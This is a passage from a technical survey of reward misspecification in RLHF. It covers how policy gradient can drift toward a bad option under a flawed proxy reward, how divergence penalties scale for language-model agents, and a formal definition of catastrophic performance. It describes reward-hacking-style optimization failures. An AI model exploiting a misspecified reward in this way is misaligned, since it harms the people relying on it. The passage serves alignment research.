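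The starting probability of X that counts as "low enough" shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so the protection is temporary. Suppose the choice between L and X is a single decision with a separate parameter for each option. The probability $p$ of choosing X grows at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2$, where training time is the learning rate times the number of steps. It reaches one half at time 108 if it starts at 1%, and at about 10,000 if it starts at 0.01%. In both cases, a short training run would look safe, but a long enough one would end up choosing X.

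Some errors help. If a mediocre output starts out more likely than the best one, policy gradient can move towards the mediocre output and stall there for a long time. A proxy that scores the mediocre output too low avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues used these results to build measures of reward-model accuracy that weight mistakes by how harmful they are. These measures usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. The theory explains how errors can differ in effect, but it assumes a single prompt, a simple policy model and exact gradients, so its results are not guaranteed to hold for a real language model.

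### Language models

Estimation is also easier for single responses, where action and occupancy penalties coincide. The density ratio is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, so no discriminator is needed. Long responses are still difficult because the ratio is a product over tokens. If the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed, then $1+\chi^2 = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

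| KL divergence from the reference model | Effective size of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 180 |
| 5 | 0.5 |

At a KL divergence of 5, labels on the reference model's responses are useless for this estimate, so people have to label the trained model's responses.

For agents that act over many turns, the two penalties are no longer the same. If the state is the full transcript, they differ only by the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, but at $\gamma=0.99$ an action divergence of 0.05 per turn, which looks harmless, corresponds to an occupancy divergence of 5. If the state is instead the condition of the outside world, such as the files the agent has edited, many transcripts lead to the same state. The occupancy divergence is then no larger than it is for transcripts and may be much smaller, but the designer has to estimate it with a discriminator.

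### What loss counts as a failure

Even an accurate bound on regret leaves open how much regret is acceptable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that regret cannot separate harm from a missed opportunity, since a policy far below the optimum may still be an improvement on having no agent. They replace the optimum with two other reference values. The baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic (this $\eta$ is unrelated to the simulation error) if

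$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

At $\eta=0$ the agent is no better than having no agent, and at $\eta=1$ it has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. In the gridworld, human activity has already moved the state close to a good location. The baseline value is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0, and no policy can exceed 10. An agent with a value of 8 is better than no agent, though its regret may be as high as 2. An agent with a value of 5 has undone 36% of the baseline's advantage over the orthogonal value.

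If the reference policy is what happens without the agent, the estimated loss can be used directly in this definition, and a policy whose loss is below $\eta(V^\emptyset-V^\perp)$ is not $\eta$-catastrophic. Suppose the designer in the example initially considers L and X equally likely to be the good destination. A trajectory unrelated to the true reward then has an average return of 0.225, so the gap to the reference policy is about 0.22. The policy that goes to X 3% of the time has a loss of at most 0.013, which is 6% of the gap. The policy that always goes to X has a return of 0, which is below the orthogonal value of 0.225.

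The orthogonal value is hard to determine in practice because its formal definition uses the trajectory distribution with the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that the choice rarely matters. In Minecraft, for instance, no very short program would describe a world with a well-built city. They do not say which $\eta$ is tolerable.

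The definition also averages over the designer's uncertainty. A design that leads to the orthogonal value with probability 0.1 and otherwise matches the baseline is 0.1-catastrophic, and so is one that is certain to lose a tenth of the gap. A designer who considers the first design much worse would need to bound the probability of a large loss as well as the average return.
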